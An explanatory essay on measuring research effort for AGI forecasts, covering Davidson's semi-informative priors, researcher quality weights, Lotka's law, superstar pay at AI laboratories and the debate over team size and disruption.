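# Individuals, Teams or Laboratories: What to Count as Research Effort Toward AGI

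## How research effort enters forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Forecasters use many kinds of evidence to estimate when AGI will arrive, including surveys of experts, trends in what AI systems can do, and estimates of the computing power required. Some also consider how much work people have already put into the problem, usually measured in researcher-years. A researcher-year is one person doing research for one year.

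A head-count is a simple measure of research effort, but it ignores enormous differences in how much scientists produce. One could adjust for this by counting an outstanding researcher as several ordinary ones. But frontier AI now comes from large company teams working on very expensive computers, so it isn't clear that individuals are the right thing to count, even with careful weighting.

### Why count effort at all

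The failure to build AGI by a given date is stronger evidence that AGI is difficult if people had tried harder to build it. The decades since 1960 would be almost no evidence of difficulty if the whole field had shut down that year, but much stronger evidence if a million people had worked on AGI full-time throughout. Future effort matters too, because a decade with ten times the research of the last one offers more chances of success. Counting more past effort therefore makes a forecaster more pessimistic, while expecting more future effort makes them more optimistic, and a new way of measuring effort can have both effects at once.

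Tom Davidson turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He then asks what probability of AGI by a given date that person should hold in 2021. The question deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. Its answer is a starting point, to be raised or lowered in light of other evidence.

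### Past effort as failed trials

The arithmetic starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. Each year of research counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After *n* failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If the field began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020. The chance of AGI is then 1/66 in the following year and about 20% by the end of 2036.

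The rule goes wrong at the beginning. With no failures yet, it gives a chance of one half, so the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% confidence and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects almost never go like that. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If that is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next trial is

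1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

The number *v*, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures lower the initial estimate of the chance of success. Someone who starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures drops to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10. Davidson mostly uses 1, which conveniently means that success is as likely as not within the first *N* − 1 trials.

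*N* is the hardest input to choose, and it affects the result the most. Davidson compared AGI with technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have resolved roughly one in 170 per year. He also checked that his figure, applied to other technologies now under development, would not predict an absurd number of breakthroughs. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per calendar year, with 1/300 as the central value, and called all the supporting arguments "fairly weak".

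From there the forecast is short. Sixty-four failures take 1/300 down to 1/364, and sixteen more trials at slowly falling odds add up to 16/379, or about 4% by 2036. (The plain-language summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. It is the output of the calculation.)

An obvious objection is that the chance of success is not the same for every attempt, which is correct as a description of invention. One reader raised it in a comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the copy of the summary on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance of success. Another reader replied that Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments, with no better odds on one than on the next. The first reader answered that inventors in ancient Greece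 could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, and that Edison's trials were only a small part of the long history of attempts.

Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. To test how much it matters, he built a version in which researchers must complete ten steps in sequence, and kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same. After about fifty years of effort, the two versions gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of each other. They were this close partly because the ten-step version includes no information about how many steps remain. A forecaster who thinks several hard steps are still to come would get a lower chance.

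### Three things to count

Nothing in the formula requires a trial to be a year. Davidson runs it with three definitions:

- one calendar year of sustained research;
- a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far;
- a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute (computing power) that anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

Davidson uses percentages because he tried the more obvious approach, making each researcher-year its own trial, and rejected it. When a field grows exponentially, most of its researcher-years fall in its last few decades, so that approach puts nearly all the probability into a period of about twenty years. That is far too confident for someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million.

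The 1% definition also follows from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *R* the total of researcher-years so far. The model makes progress depend on the number of researchers and on what they already know:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L* · *A*^*φ*

Here *δ* is a constant, and *φ* determines whether past progress makes new progress easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). If *φ* is below 1, adding up progress over time gives *A* = *k* · *R*^*m*, where *k* is a constant and *m* = 1/(1 − *φ*). Each 1% rise in *R* then raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, *m* is 2 and *A* rises by 2.01%. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of bringing AGI, and the researcher-year trial follows. This assumption is a judgement about how discovery works, and the economic model provides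 no support for it.

The 1% rule already gives earlier researcher-years more weight. A trial takes 10 researcher-years when the running total is 1,000, but 10,000 when the total is a million. A year of work at the earlier point therefore counts for a thousand times as much as a year at the later one, whoever does it.

For compute, Davidson would have preferred to use the total for all AI research to date, but that is harder to measure and forecast, so he uses the largest single system as a proxy. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute, although part of the 15% comes from allowing a later starting date. He gives the three definitions of research effort equal weight.

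### Where quality comes in

Defining a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort makes the forecast depend on how fast effort grows, and much less on how large it is. If the total grows by 11% a year, each year contains between ten and eleven trials; at 4.3%, it contains about four. Davidson uses 4.3% as the ordinary growth rate of a research field. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would if each calendar year were a trial. Because AI research grows faster, its forecast probability of AGI is higher.

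So he needed a growth rate for AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality". None of his sources reported one. They did not even report growth in plain numbers of researchers. What he found was a collection of stand-ins:

| Stand-in | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |
| AI publications, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| AI publications, last ten years of that period | 3% |
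| Peer-reviewed AI papers, over about twenty years | 11.4% |

Davidson chose the last of these, from the AI Index 2019, and rounded it to 11%. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of what he wanted. It can rise because each researcher publishes more, it misses researchers whose employers keep results secret, and it counts a landmark paper the same as a forgettable one.

The 4.3% benchmark is the average growth, from 1930 to 2014, in what the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues call the "effective number of researchers" in the United States. The calculation therefore compares papers in one field with effective researchers in a whole economy. In the notes to the 2021 edition on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson adds that a few large, slow-growing fields may dominate the national average. If so, a typical field grows faster than 4.3%, and AI's growth looks less unusual.

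An estimate of how average researcher quality had changed would have been enough to control for quality, without scoring every researcher. Weighting individuals is a more specific proposal and relies on assumptions that Davidson's remark does not.

### Unit, weight and aggregation rule

Any figure for research effort depends on three separate choices, which people often make all at once. The unit of effort is the thing counted, such as a person, a laboratory or an amount of compute. The quality weight is a number that makes one unit count for more than another of the same kind. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the weighted units into one total, called the effective effort.

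A hypothetical laboratory has five people working for one year. An average researcher in the field has a weight of 1, and these five have weights of 6, 2, 1, ½ and ½.

| Unit | Weights | Aggregation rule | Effort in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | All equal to 1 | Add them up | 5 researcher-years |
| Person | 6, 2, 1, ½, ½ | Add them up | 10 weighted researcher-years |
| Person | 6, 2, 1, ½, ½ | Everyone works at the level of the strongest | 30 weighted researcher-years |
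| Person | 6, 2, 1, ½, ½ | Everyone works at the level of the weakest | 2½ weighted researcher-years |
| Laboratory | Equal to 1 | Add up laboratories | 1 laboratory-year |
| Laboratory | 3, for a laboratory three times as productive as average | Add up laboratories | 3 weighted laboratory-years |

The same five people with the same abilities count as 2½, 10 or 30, depending only on the aggregation rule. The choice of rule changes the total more than the choice of whether to weight them. These choices also affect measured growth. If the laboratory hires five more people with a weight of ½ each, its head-count doubles, its weighted sum rises by a quarter, and the number of laboratories stays at one.

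Davidson measures labour, *L*, as the number of researchers, so twice as many do twice as much. In a note, he considers raising *L* to a power below 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way or duplicate work. He leaves this out because it would slow AI and the benchmark in the same proportion. This holds if the power is the same for AI as for research in general, which is an open question for a field that has moved into large laboratories. For future work, he also suggests trying a formula that combines labour and compute in a single total, *L*^*α* · *C*^(1 − *α*), where *C* is compute and *α* is the share of labour. In that formula, extra researchers contribute more when they have more compute, which a sum of individuals cannot express.

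### The argument for weighting individuals

The case for giving each researcher a quality weight runs as follows:

1. Individual output is very unequal.
2. The inequality reflects what the individuals themselves contribute.
3. Their contributions add up.
4. So research effort should be a sum of weighted individuals.

Few people dispute that researchers' output is unequal, at least as measured by papers and citations. But output depends on a researcher's circumstances as well as on what the researcher does. If one of two equally able researchers has ten times the compute and publishes three times as much, weighting them by publications would attribute the effect of the extra compute to the researcher's ability. A forecaster who also counted compute separately would then count it twice.

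For individual weights to add up, a researcher must contribute the same amount whoever they work with. If the strongest member of the invented laboratory moved to a rival, the first laboratory's total should fall by 6, the rival's should rise by 6, and the field's should stay the same. But if that person's results depended on the engineers left behind, the field's total would fall. Individual ability would still matter a great deal, but no fixed number could capture it, and it might be better to assign the weight to the team.

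The conclusion holds if both of these premises are true, but neither follows from unequal output. Even if both are true, a weighted sum grows at the same rate as a head-count as long as the average weight stays the same.

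## What unequal output and pay show about individual researchers

The case for weighting researchers individually begins with a pattern that the American statistician Alfred Lotka described in 1926. Lotka counted how often each author's name appeared in the 1907 to 1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a guide to the chemistry literature. He covered only names beginning with A or B and, according to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), credited only the senior author of a joint paper, which gave him 6,891 authors. He also counted the contributors listed in a history of physics.

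In both fields, the number of people with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. *Lotka and information science* (Voos, 1974) gives the example of 100 authors who write one paper each, which implies 25 authors with two papers and 11 with three. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) states that about 60% of all contributors appear only once. The table applies the same rule to a field with 10,000 single-paper authors and a maximum of 100 papers per author.

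| Papers per author | Authors | Papers in total | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 19% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3,333 | 6% |
| 4 | 625 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 5–9 | 1,162 | 7,456 | 14% |
| 10–100 | 952 | 23,584 | 45% |

Authors with ten or more papers make up 6% of this field but write 45% of its papers. If effort were measured by head-count, they would account for 6% of it.

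The skew of the distribution depends on who is in the sample. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had won a competitive national fellowship. Their paper counts fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, much better than a power law like Lotka's. The fitted lognormal implies that the top 1% of fellows wrote about 6% of the papers, compared with about 18% in the table above. The study admitted only people with at least ten articles, so it excludes the one-paper authors who dominate Lotka's count. Frontier AI laboratories also hire selectively, so the differences among their researchers may be closer to those among the fellows than to those among Lotka's chemists.

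### Several skills multiplied together

In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why output varied so much among research laboratory staff. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes his answer. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes the journal requires. If the researcher has some probability of succeeding at each step, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities.

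Multiplication turns modest differences into large ones:

| Researcher | Skills, where 1 is average | Output, where 1 is average |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse at everything | Eight at 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Average | Eight at 1 | 1 |
| Slightly better at everything | Eight at 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Much better at everything | Eight at 1.5 | 25.6 |
| Much better, with one serious weakness | Seven at 1.5, one at 0.1 | 1.7 |

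A researcher who is 20% better than average at every step produces about 25 times as much as one who is 20% worse at every step. This is probably the best argument for weighting researchers individually, because it explains large differences in output without assuming anyone has superhuman ability.

It is hard to confirm, however. Zener (1968) tried to infer the number of factors from the shape of a laboratory's productivity curve. In the typical curve Zener shows, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a small group wrote a large part of the papers. But the shape determines the number of factors only if one assumes how each factor varies from person to person, and other processes produce similar curves.

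Readers of the blog post raised a more direct problem for weighting, which is that collaborators can cover for each other's weak skills. If the last researcher in the table finds a co-author who is much better than average at the missing skill, their joint output rises from 1.7 to 25.6. Most of that output exists only because the two work together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. So although Shockley's explanation supports the claim that individuals differ greatly, it undermines the idea that their contributions add up. One reader also pointed out that being able to work on a problem includes getting the money for it, which is only partly a personal skill.

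### A stable factor and a lot of luck

Papers vary in importance, so a forecaster would want to weight researchers by more than how many papers they write. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used citations to separate ability from luck. The study took 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers.

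The simplest explanation would be that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery and that prolific physicists just buy more tickets. This didn't fit, because the most highly cited papers tended to come from people whose other papers also did well. The authors therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, *Q*:

citations of a paper = *Q* · *p*

Here *p* is the project's potential, which the model treats as luck and draws from the same distribution for everyone. *Q* is a number assigned to each scientist that stays constant throughout their career.

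On a logarithmic scale, *p* has a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, so *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how well a single paper does. Over twenty papers, most of the luck in *p* averages out, and *Q* accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the average.

This is evidence of lasting differences between scientists. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of their work by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by *Q* also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

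But the differences are smaller than the term "10× researchers" might suggest. With the variances above, a physicist at the 99th percentile has a *Q* about 2.9 times the median. Multiplying *Q* by the number of papers, to allow for people who write more as well as better, raises the ratio to about seven. These physicists had all survived decades of academic selection, so a sample that included people who left early might show a wider spread.

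It is also unclear how much of *Q* belongs to the person. Sinatra and colleagues repeated the analysis with an algorithm that gives co-authors unequal shares of the credit and, in another check, left out individual collaborators. Neither check changed the results much. But they found no simple explanation for why some scientists have a higher *Q*, and note that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected something other than ability. In Northeastern University's *New study*, a news article about the research, Sinatra says that *Q* is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist". It describes how other scientists perceive the work, and may reflect where someone studied, where they live and even their gender. A physicist who spent thirty years at an excellent laboratory could have a high and stable *Q* because of the laboratory. Separating the person's contribution from the laboratory's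 requires observing the same people in different surroundings, which is part of the appeal of a citation index estimated from teamwork.

### Advantage and credit

Equally able people can end up with very unequal records because early success attracts grants, students and invitations, which make further success more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price built a mathematical model of the process that has an inverse-square law like Lotka's as a limiting case.

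Suppose two equally able researchers have one paper each. They then get a hundred more chances to publish, and each chance goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's share of the papers so far. Either researcher is exactly as likely to finish with 90 of the 102 papers as with 51. About half the time, one finishes with at least three times as many papers as the other. In those cases, a forecaster who looked only at their records would give the leader at least three times the weight, and would probably feel confident about it, because the leader's share becomes quite stable after the first few dozen papers.

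The cause may not matter much for predicting what one researcher will do next, because someone with good funding will probably keep it. It matters more for estimating a total. In this example there are 102 papers whoever is lucky, and one researcher's advantage comes entirely at the other's expense. Replacing the loser with a second winner would not produce any more papers.

Rules for sharing credit among co-authors can change the ranking as well. Suppose one researcher writes ten papers alone, while another writes thirty, each with five co-authors. Full counting gives every author credit for a whole paper, so the second researcher leads 30 to 10. Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the first leads 10 to 5. Under Lotka's method, the second researcher would get credit only for the papers on which they were the senior author.

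Full counting also gives 190 credits for these 40 papers, so it exaggerates the output of any field in which teams are growing. Fractional counting gets the total right, but its equal shares are arbitrary, so the person who had the idea gets as much credit as the person who checked the references.

### Whether productivity or collaboration comes first

Prolific scientists usually have many co-authors. If they are prolific because of their co-authors, individual weights would credit them with other people's work. The weights would be easier to defend if the co-authors joined these scientists because they were already prolific.

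Frota and colleagues looked for signs of whether papers or co-authors came first. Among the Brazilian fellows, 1% more papers went with about 1.3% more co-authors. When they grouped the fellows by number of papers, the standard deviation of the number of co-authors in each group was always close to the average. This would be expected if the number of co-authors followed a geometric distribution whose average depended on the number of papers. When they grouped the fellows by number of co-authors instead, the pattern for papers was much less regular.

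They then used the geometric rule to generate artificial data in both directions and compared the results with the real careers. The match was good when papers determined co-authors (p = 0.40) and poor when co-authors determined papers (p = 0.01). When they repeated the test by field, they could reject the idea that co-authors determine papers only in engineering and in the exact and earth sciences, with biology on the borderline. Results in the other five fields were inconclusive, and none favoured that idea.

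Frota and colleagues caution that this is a light form of causal inference. It uses career totals, which don't show what happened first. It also applies the same geometric rule to both directions, though collaboration might well affect output according to a different one.

Using the result to justify weights is also difficult because the study counts every co-authored paper in full. In the laboratory sciences, where the result is clearest, many of a researcher's co-authors belong to the same group, so the measured productivity of the group's head already includes the work of students and staff.

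The same study also found signs of cumulative advantage. Inequality in the number of papers was greater among fellows further into their careers, and rose steadily with each decade. Inequality in the number of co-authors was higher overall but didn't rise as steadily. So even if productivity comes first, some of it may result from the position that earlier success brought.

In *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019), Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues argued instead that working with more people makes individuals more productive. They studied about two million users of GitHub, where programmers work on shared code, and 700,000 editors of Wikipedia. During a GitHub project's first three months, members of two-person groups uploaded changes about 15 times each on average, and members of ten-person groups about 22 times.

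Larger projects may attract more motivated people, so Murić and colleagues also compared the same person's work on projects of different sizes. GitHub users made about 2.8 more uploads to a project for every additional collaborator. The effect was much smaller on Wikipedia. The gains eventually shrank on both sites as groups grew, and Murić and colleagues estimate that the effect begins to fade at about ten members.

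Uploads are a crude measure of programming and an even cruder one of research. People also choose their projects, and an exciting project can attract more collaborators and more work from each of them, even if neither causes the other. Extra work on one project might mean less work on another.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Frota and colleagues compared the careers of different people, while Murić and colleagues compared the same person's work in different groups. A scientist can be prolific before acquiring many collaborators and still do more in some groups than in others. Frota and colleagues also review earlier studies that followed people over time, which found that collaboration and productivity can each increase the other. Co-authorship raised economists' productivity. Among Italian academics, past productivity generally led to more collaboration,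 but only some kinds of collaboration raised later productivity.

Murić's comparison poses the bigger problem of the two for individual weights, because a fixed weight assumes that a person contributes the same amount in every group. But the evidence comes from volunteers editing code and encyclopedia pages, so the size of the effect is not a reliable guide to AI laboratories.

### What AI laboratories pay for

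Employers see much more of a researcher's work than citation counts capture, so pay might seem a better basis for weights. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for the most sought-after people at frontier laboratories, a ratio of about 600. Most of these top earners' colleagues make about $1 million.

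Shockley had noticed the opposite mismatch in the laboratories of the 1950s, where the best researcher might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one but produce ten times as much. He concluded that managers should spend their money on the very best researchers. Pay differences in those laboratories understated differences in output, though today's may overstate them.

The economist Sherwin Rosen described how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay, which he called the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger amount of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for it. Musicians meet both conditions, because a recording can reach any number of listeners and going to two Ed Sheeran concerts doesn't make up for missing Taylor Swift. Plumbers don't meet the first, because they can fix only one sink at a time. In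 American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

Epoch AI argues that AI research also meets both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all of its users, who number almost a billion for ChatGPT. And a laboratory can't replace good judgement with more staff, because it has only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

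Suppose, using invented figures, that each insight in the example is worth $40 million to the laboratory and that a very good researcher earns $1 million. The laboratory could then pay the superstar up to $41 million and be no worse off, and competition from other laboratories would push the salary towards that limit. At the limit, the superstar would earn 41 times as much for producing 1.5 times as many insights. If the market grew until an insight was worth $80 million, the ratio could rise to 81 without any change in ability.

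The example depends heavily on the very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If each of them independently had a one-in-five chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them together would average 3.6 insights from the ten experiments, more than the superstar's three. Independence is plausible when people are interpreting results, because a second person often notices what the first one missed. A second person helps less with choosing experiments, because the two can still run only ten. The superstar effect is therefore strongest when researchers are deciding which experiments to run.

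Several other things raise pay without reflecting research ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Famous researchers also attract other researchers. Laboratories that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning, and they may also misjudge who is good. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had previously paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. A price like that covers a group of people and the researchers who follow them, so it can't be used as one person's quality weight.

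Still, several well-informed companies probably wouldn't bid this much for people who were no better than their colleagues. If a laboratory could get the same results from ten cheaper researchers, it would presumably hire them. The salaries are good evidence that some researchers have a scarce ability that extra staff can't replace, but it is much harder to infer from pay how much better those researchers are. Axios reports that they offer, among other things, experience of running enormous experiments and judgement about which ideas to pursue. This judgement is a large part of what people in the field call research taste, and researchers have begun to test it directly. Axios also reports that top researchers consider access to computing power when deciding where to work, which suggests that they expect to achieve more in some places than in others.

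### Converting spending into researchers

One widely used measure of research effort treats pay as a quality weight. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose series supplies the 4.3% benchmark in Davidson's forecast, calculate the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research and development spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If that wage is $100,000, a company that spends $100 million on research has 1,000 effective researchers, whether it employs 1,000 people at that wage or 200 people at five times as much.

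Weighting researchers by pay is a convenient way to allow for quality when nobody has measured it. It works if pay is proportional to contribution, so that someone who earns five times the standard wage does the work of five standard researchers. But the superstar effect arises when five ordinary people can't replace one exceptional person. Their relative pay then depends on the size of the market and what rival employers offer, as well as on what each person can do.

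At a skilled wage of $100,000, a researcher on $30 million counts as 300 effective researchers. If a rival's offer doubles that salary, measured effort rises by another 300, although the same person is doing the same work. Such salaries were too rare to affect the total much in Bloom's series for the whole American economy, so this problem probably doesn't distort the 4.3% figure. They affect the total more at a frontier AI laboratory. Much of the laboratory's spending also goes on computers, and dividing its whole budget by a wage would count those as people too.

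### Whether more researchers bring more ideas

Unequal ability affects a forecast mainly when the number of researchers is growing. In an online discussion of how much people's performance varies, one commenter wondered whether the rapid increase in AI researchers was producing a similar increase in ideas. If a few people have most of the ideas, and those people would have worked on AI anyway, ideas might grow much more slowly than the number of researchers. The commenter guessed that the distribution was less extreme, with the top 1% of researchers contributing perhaps 10% of the ideas.

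On that guess, the effect is small. If the field doubles in size and all the newcomers resemble the other 99%, the number of ideas per year rises by 91% instead of 100%. The loss would be greater with a distribution like the one in Lotka's table. If the authors with ten or more papers were all in the field already and the newcomers resembled everyone else, doubling the field would raise output by only 58%. Another doubling with similar newcomers would add 73%, because the original top authors would by then produce a smaller share of the output. A fixed group of outstanding people therefore makes effective effort grow more slowly than the head-count at first, but the two growth rates gradually converge. These figures assume that contributions add up and that, contrary to the commenter's expectation, none of the newcomers are among the best.

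Another participant suggested comparing total research hours with total output, which avoids guessing the distribution. Bloom and colleagues had done this for several technologies and found output per researcher falling in every case they studied. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The first commenter thought AI might be different, since a young field probably has many more promising paths than an established technology approaching physical limits. One could check this by looking at how widely papers at the main machine-learning conferences cite other work, or at how many different institutions produce record results.

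Output per researcher can fall because later recruits are less able or because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The wage-based measure would distinguish between these causes if pay tracked ability, since weaker recruits would earn less and so count for less. But in a field where bidding wars set top salaries, a fall in output per effective researcher might mean only that researchers had become more expensive.

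## The growth of teams in science and of company laboratories in AI

Output per researcher can also fall because each result takes more people. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University measured the shift from individual to team research across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million American patents. They counted any paper with more than one author, or patent with more than one inventor, as team work.

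| Area | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 1955–2000 | Average authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 1955–2000 | Teams' share of papers rose from 19% to 57% |
| Social sciences | 1955–2000 | Teams' share of papers rose from 17.5% to 51.5% |
| Arts and humanities | 1975–2000 | Solo authors still wrote over 90% of papers |
| US patents | 1975–2000 | Average inventors per patent rose from 1.7 to 2.3 |

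Teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering, all 54 subfields of the social sciences and all 36 areas of patenting.

Papers by teams also attracted more citations than solo papers, and the gap widened. In science and engineering, they had 1.7 times as many citations in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations, which bigger teams have more chances to make, lowered the ratio by only 5–10%. Growth in team size does not fully explain the widening gap, because papers with exactly two authors went from 1.3 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s to 1.74 times as many in the 1990s.

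The change was greatest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, solo authors in science and engineering were more likely than teams to write them. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

These ratios are per paper, but a forecaster who counts researcher-years needs ratios per person. If a two-author paper gets 1.74 times the citations of a solo paper, an equal split gives each author 0.87, less than the solo author gets. This doesn't show that pairs are less productive, because each author may have spent less time on the paper, and citation records don't measure time. For the most highly cited papers, the ratio of 6.3 is well above the number of authors on a typical paper, so teams were ahead even per author. But teamwork may not be the cause, because strong researchers tend to work with one another, and expensive projects may need more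 people and attract more attention anyway.

### The burden of knowledge

Expensive equipment probably helps explain why teams have grown in laboratory sciences, but it can't explain much of the growth in mathematics, economics or sociology. The number of researchers in a field doesn't explain much either. In science and engineering, Wuchty and colleagues found that doubling the size of a subfield went with an increase of only about 2% in average team size.

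Jones proposed another explanation in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising, which means that a project one person could once have done alone now needs several people. Jones turned this into a mathematical model and compared it with the careers of American inventors. As the model predicts, their age at first invention, their specialisation and their use of teams all increased over time.

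If this is right, a researcher-year produces less than it used to, even if researchers are as able as ever. Adding up individual researchers also becomes a more doubtful way to measure effort, for the same reason as with Shockley's multiplied skills. Two specialists who each know half of what a project needs can finish it only together.

Counting teams instead of individuals avoids dividing a project among the people who work on it, but it changes the measured growth rate of research effort. The number of authors per paper in science and engineering grew by about 1.4% a year between 1955 and 2000. If the number of researchers in a field grew by 4.3% a year, the benchmark rate in Davidson's forecast, and team size grew by 1.4% a year, the number of teams would grow by about 2.9% a year. This assumes that everyone belongs to one team at a time.

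### Whether small teams are more original

A paper that opens a new subject can get as many citations as one that completes an old one. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) tried to distinguish these two kinds of work across more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019, and its result became one of the best-known findings about teams.

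They used an index of disruption based on what later authors cite:

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite its references but not the paper. *D* is close to 1 if everyone who cites a paper ignores its sources, which means the paper has replaced them. *D* is negative if everyone cites the paper together with its sources, which means the paper has developed them. One of their examples of development is the experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium gas. It won a Nobel Prize, but later papers almost always cite it alongside the earlier work that had proposed that such a condensate was possible.

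Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Between one member and fifty, it dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software, according to AcaWiki's summary of the *Nature* version of *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

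Nearly two-thirds of the link between small teams and original work remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes and allowed for differences in topic. A preference for small teams among original people therefore seems to explain only part of the link. This result adds to the difficulty that the GitHub study raised for fixed individual weights.

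This evidence has a large gap where AI is concerned. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but computing and engineering were consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields publish much of their best work at conferences, and the database covered only journals.

### The dispute over the index

The index depends on how many references a paper has, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 40 cite it with its references, and 100 cite only the references. *D* is then (60 − 40)/200, or 0.10. Now suppose the paper had listed a dozen more references. Five of the 60 also cite one of the added references, and another 800 papers cite the added references but not the paper. *D* falls to (55 − 45)/1,000, or 0.01, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams tend to write longer reference lists, so they would score lower even if their work were equally original.

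Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for this in a study of 7.8 million articles. They found that the relationship between *D* and team size was tiny and turned positive from about eight authors. They also objected to percentiles, because most papers have a *D* very close to zero, so a trivial difference can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. The 2001 paper on the human genome has an almost neutral *D* of −0.017, yet ranks in the bottom 6%.

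In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) pointed out in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years. Lin and colleagues also found a positive link between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but it became negative with windows of ten years or more. The link also changed from positive to negative when they followed the same 676,831 papers from 2005 for twenty years instead of five. They attribute the change to small teams' best ideas taking longer to catch on.

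The latest contribution, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), contradicts the finding that smaller teams are more disruptive. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by teams until their lists were as short as those of solo authors, then recalculated the disruption score, *D*. Larger teams scored lower in the original data but higher after the deletions. This was true for every citation window from two to thirty years, so waiting longer for citations doesn't restore the small teams' advantage.

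It is still not quite a refutation, because Lin and colleagues had also used regression to adjust for the number of references, and had adjusted for citations as well. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what to hold constant.

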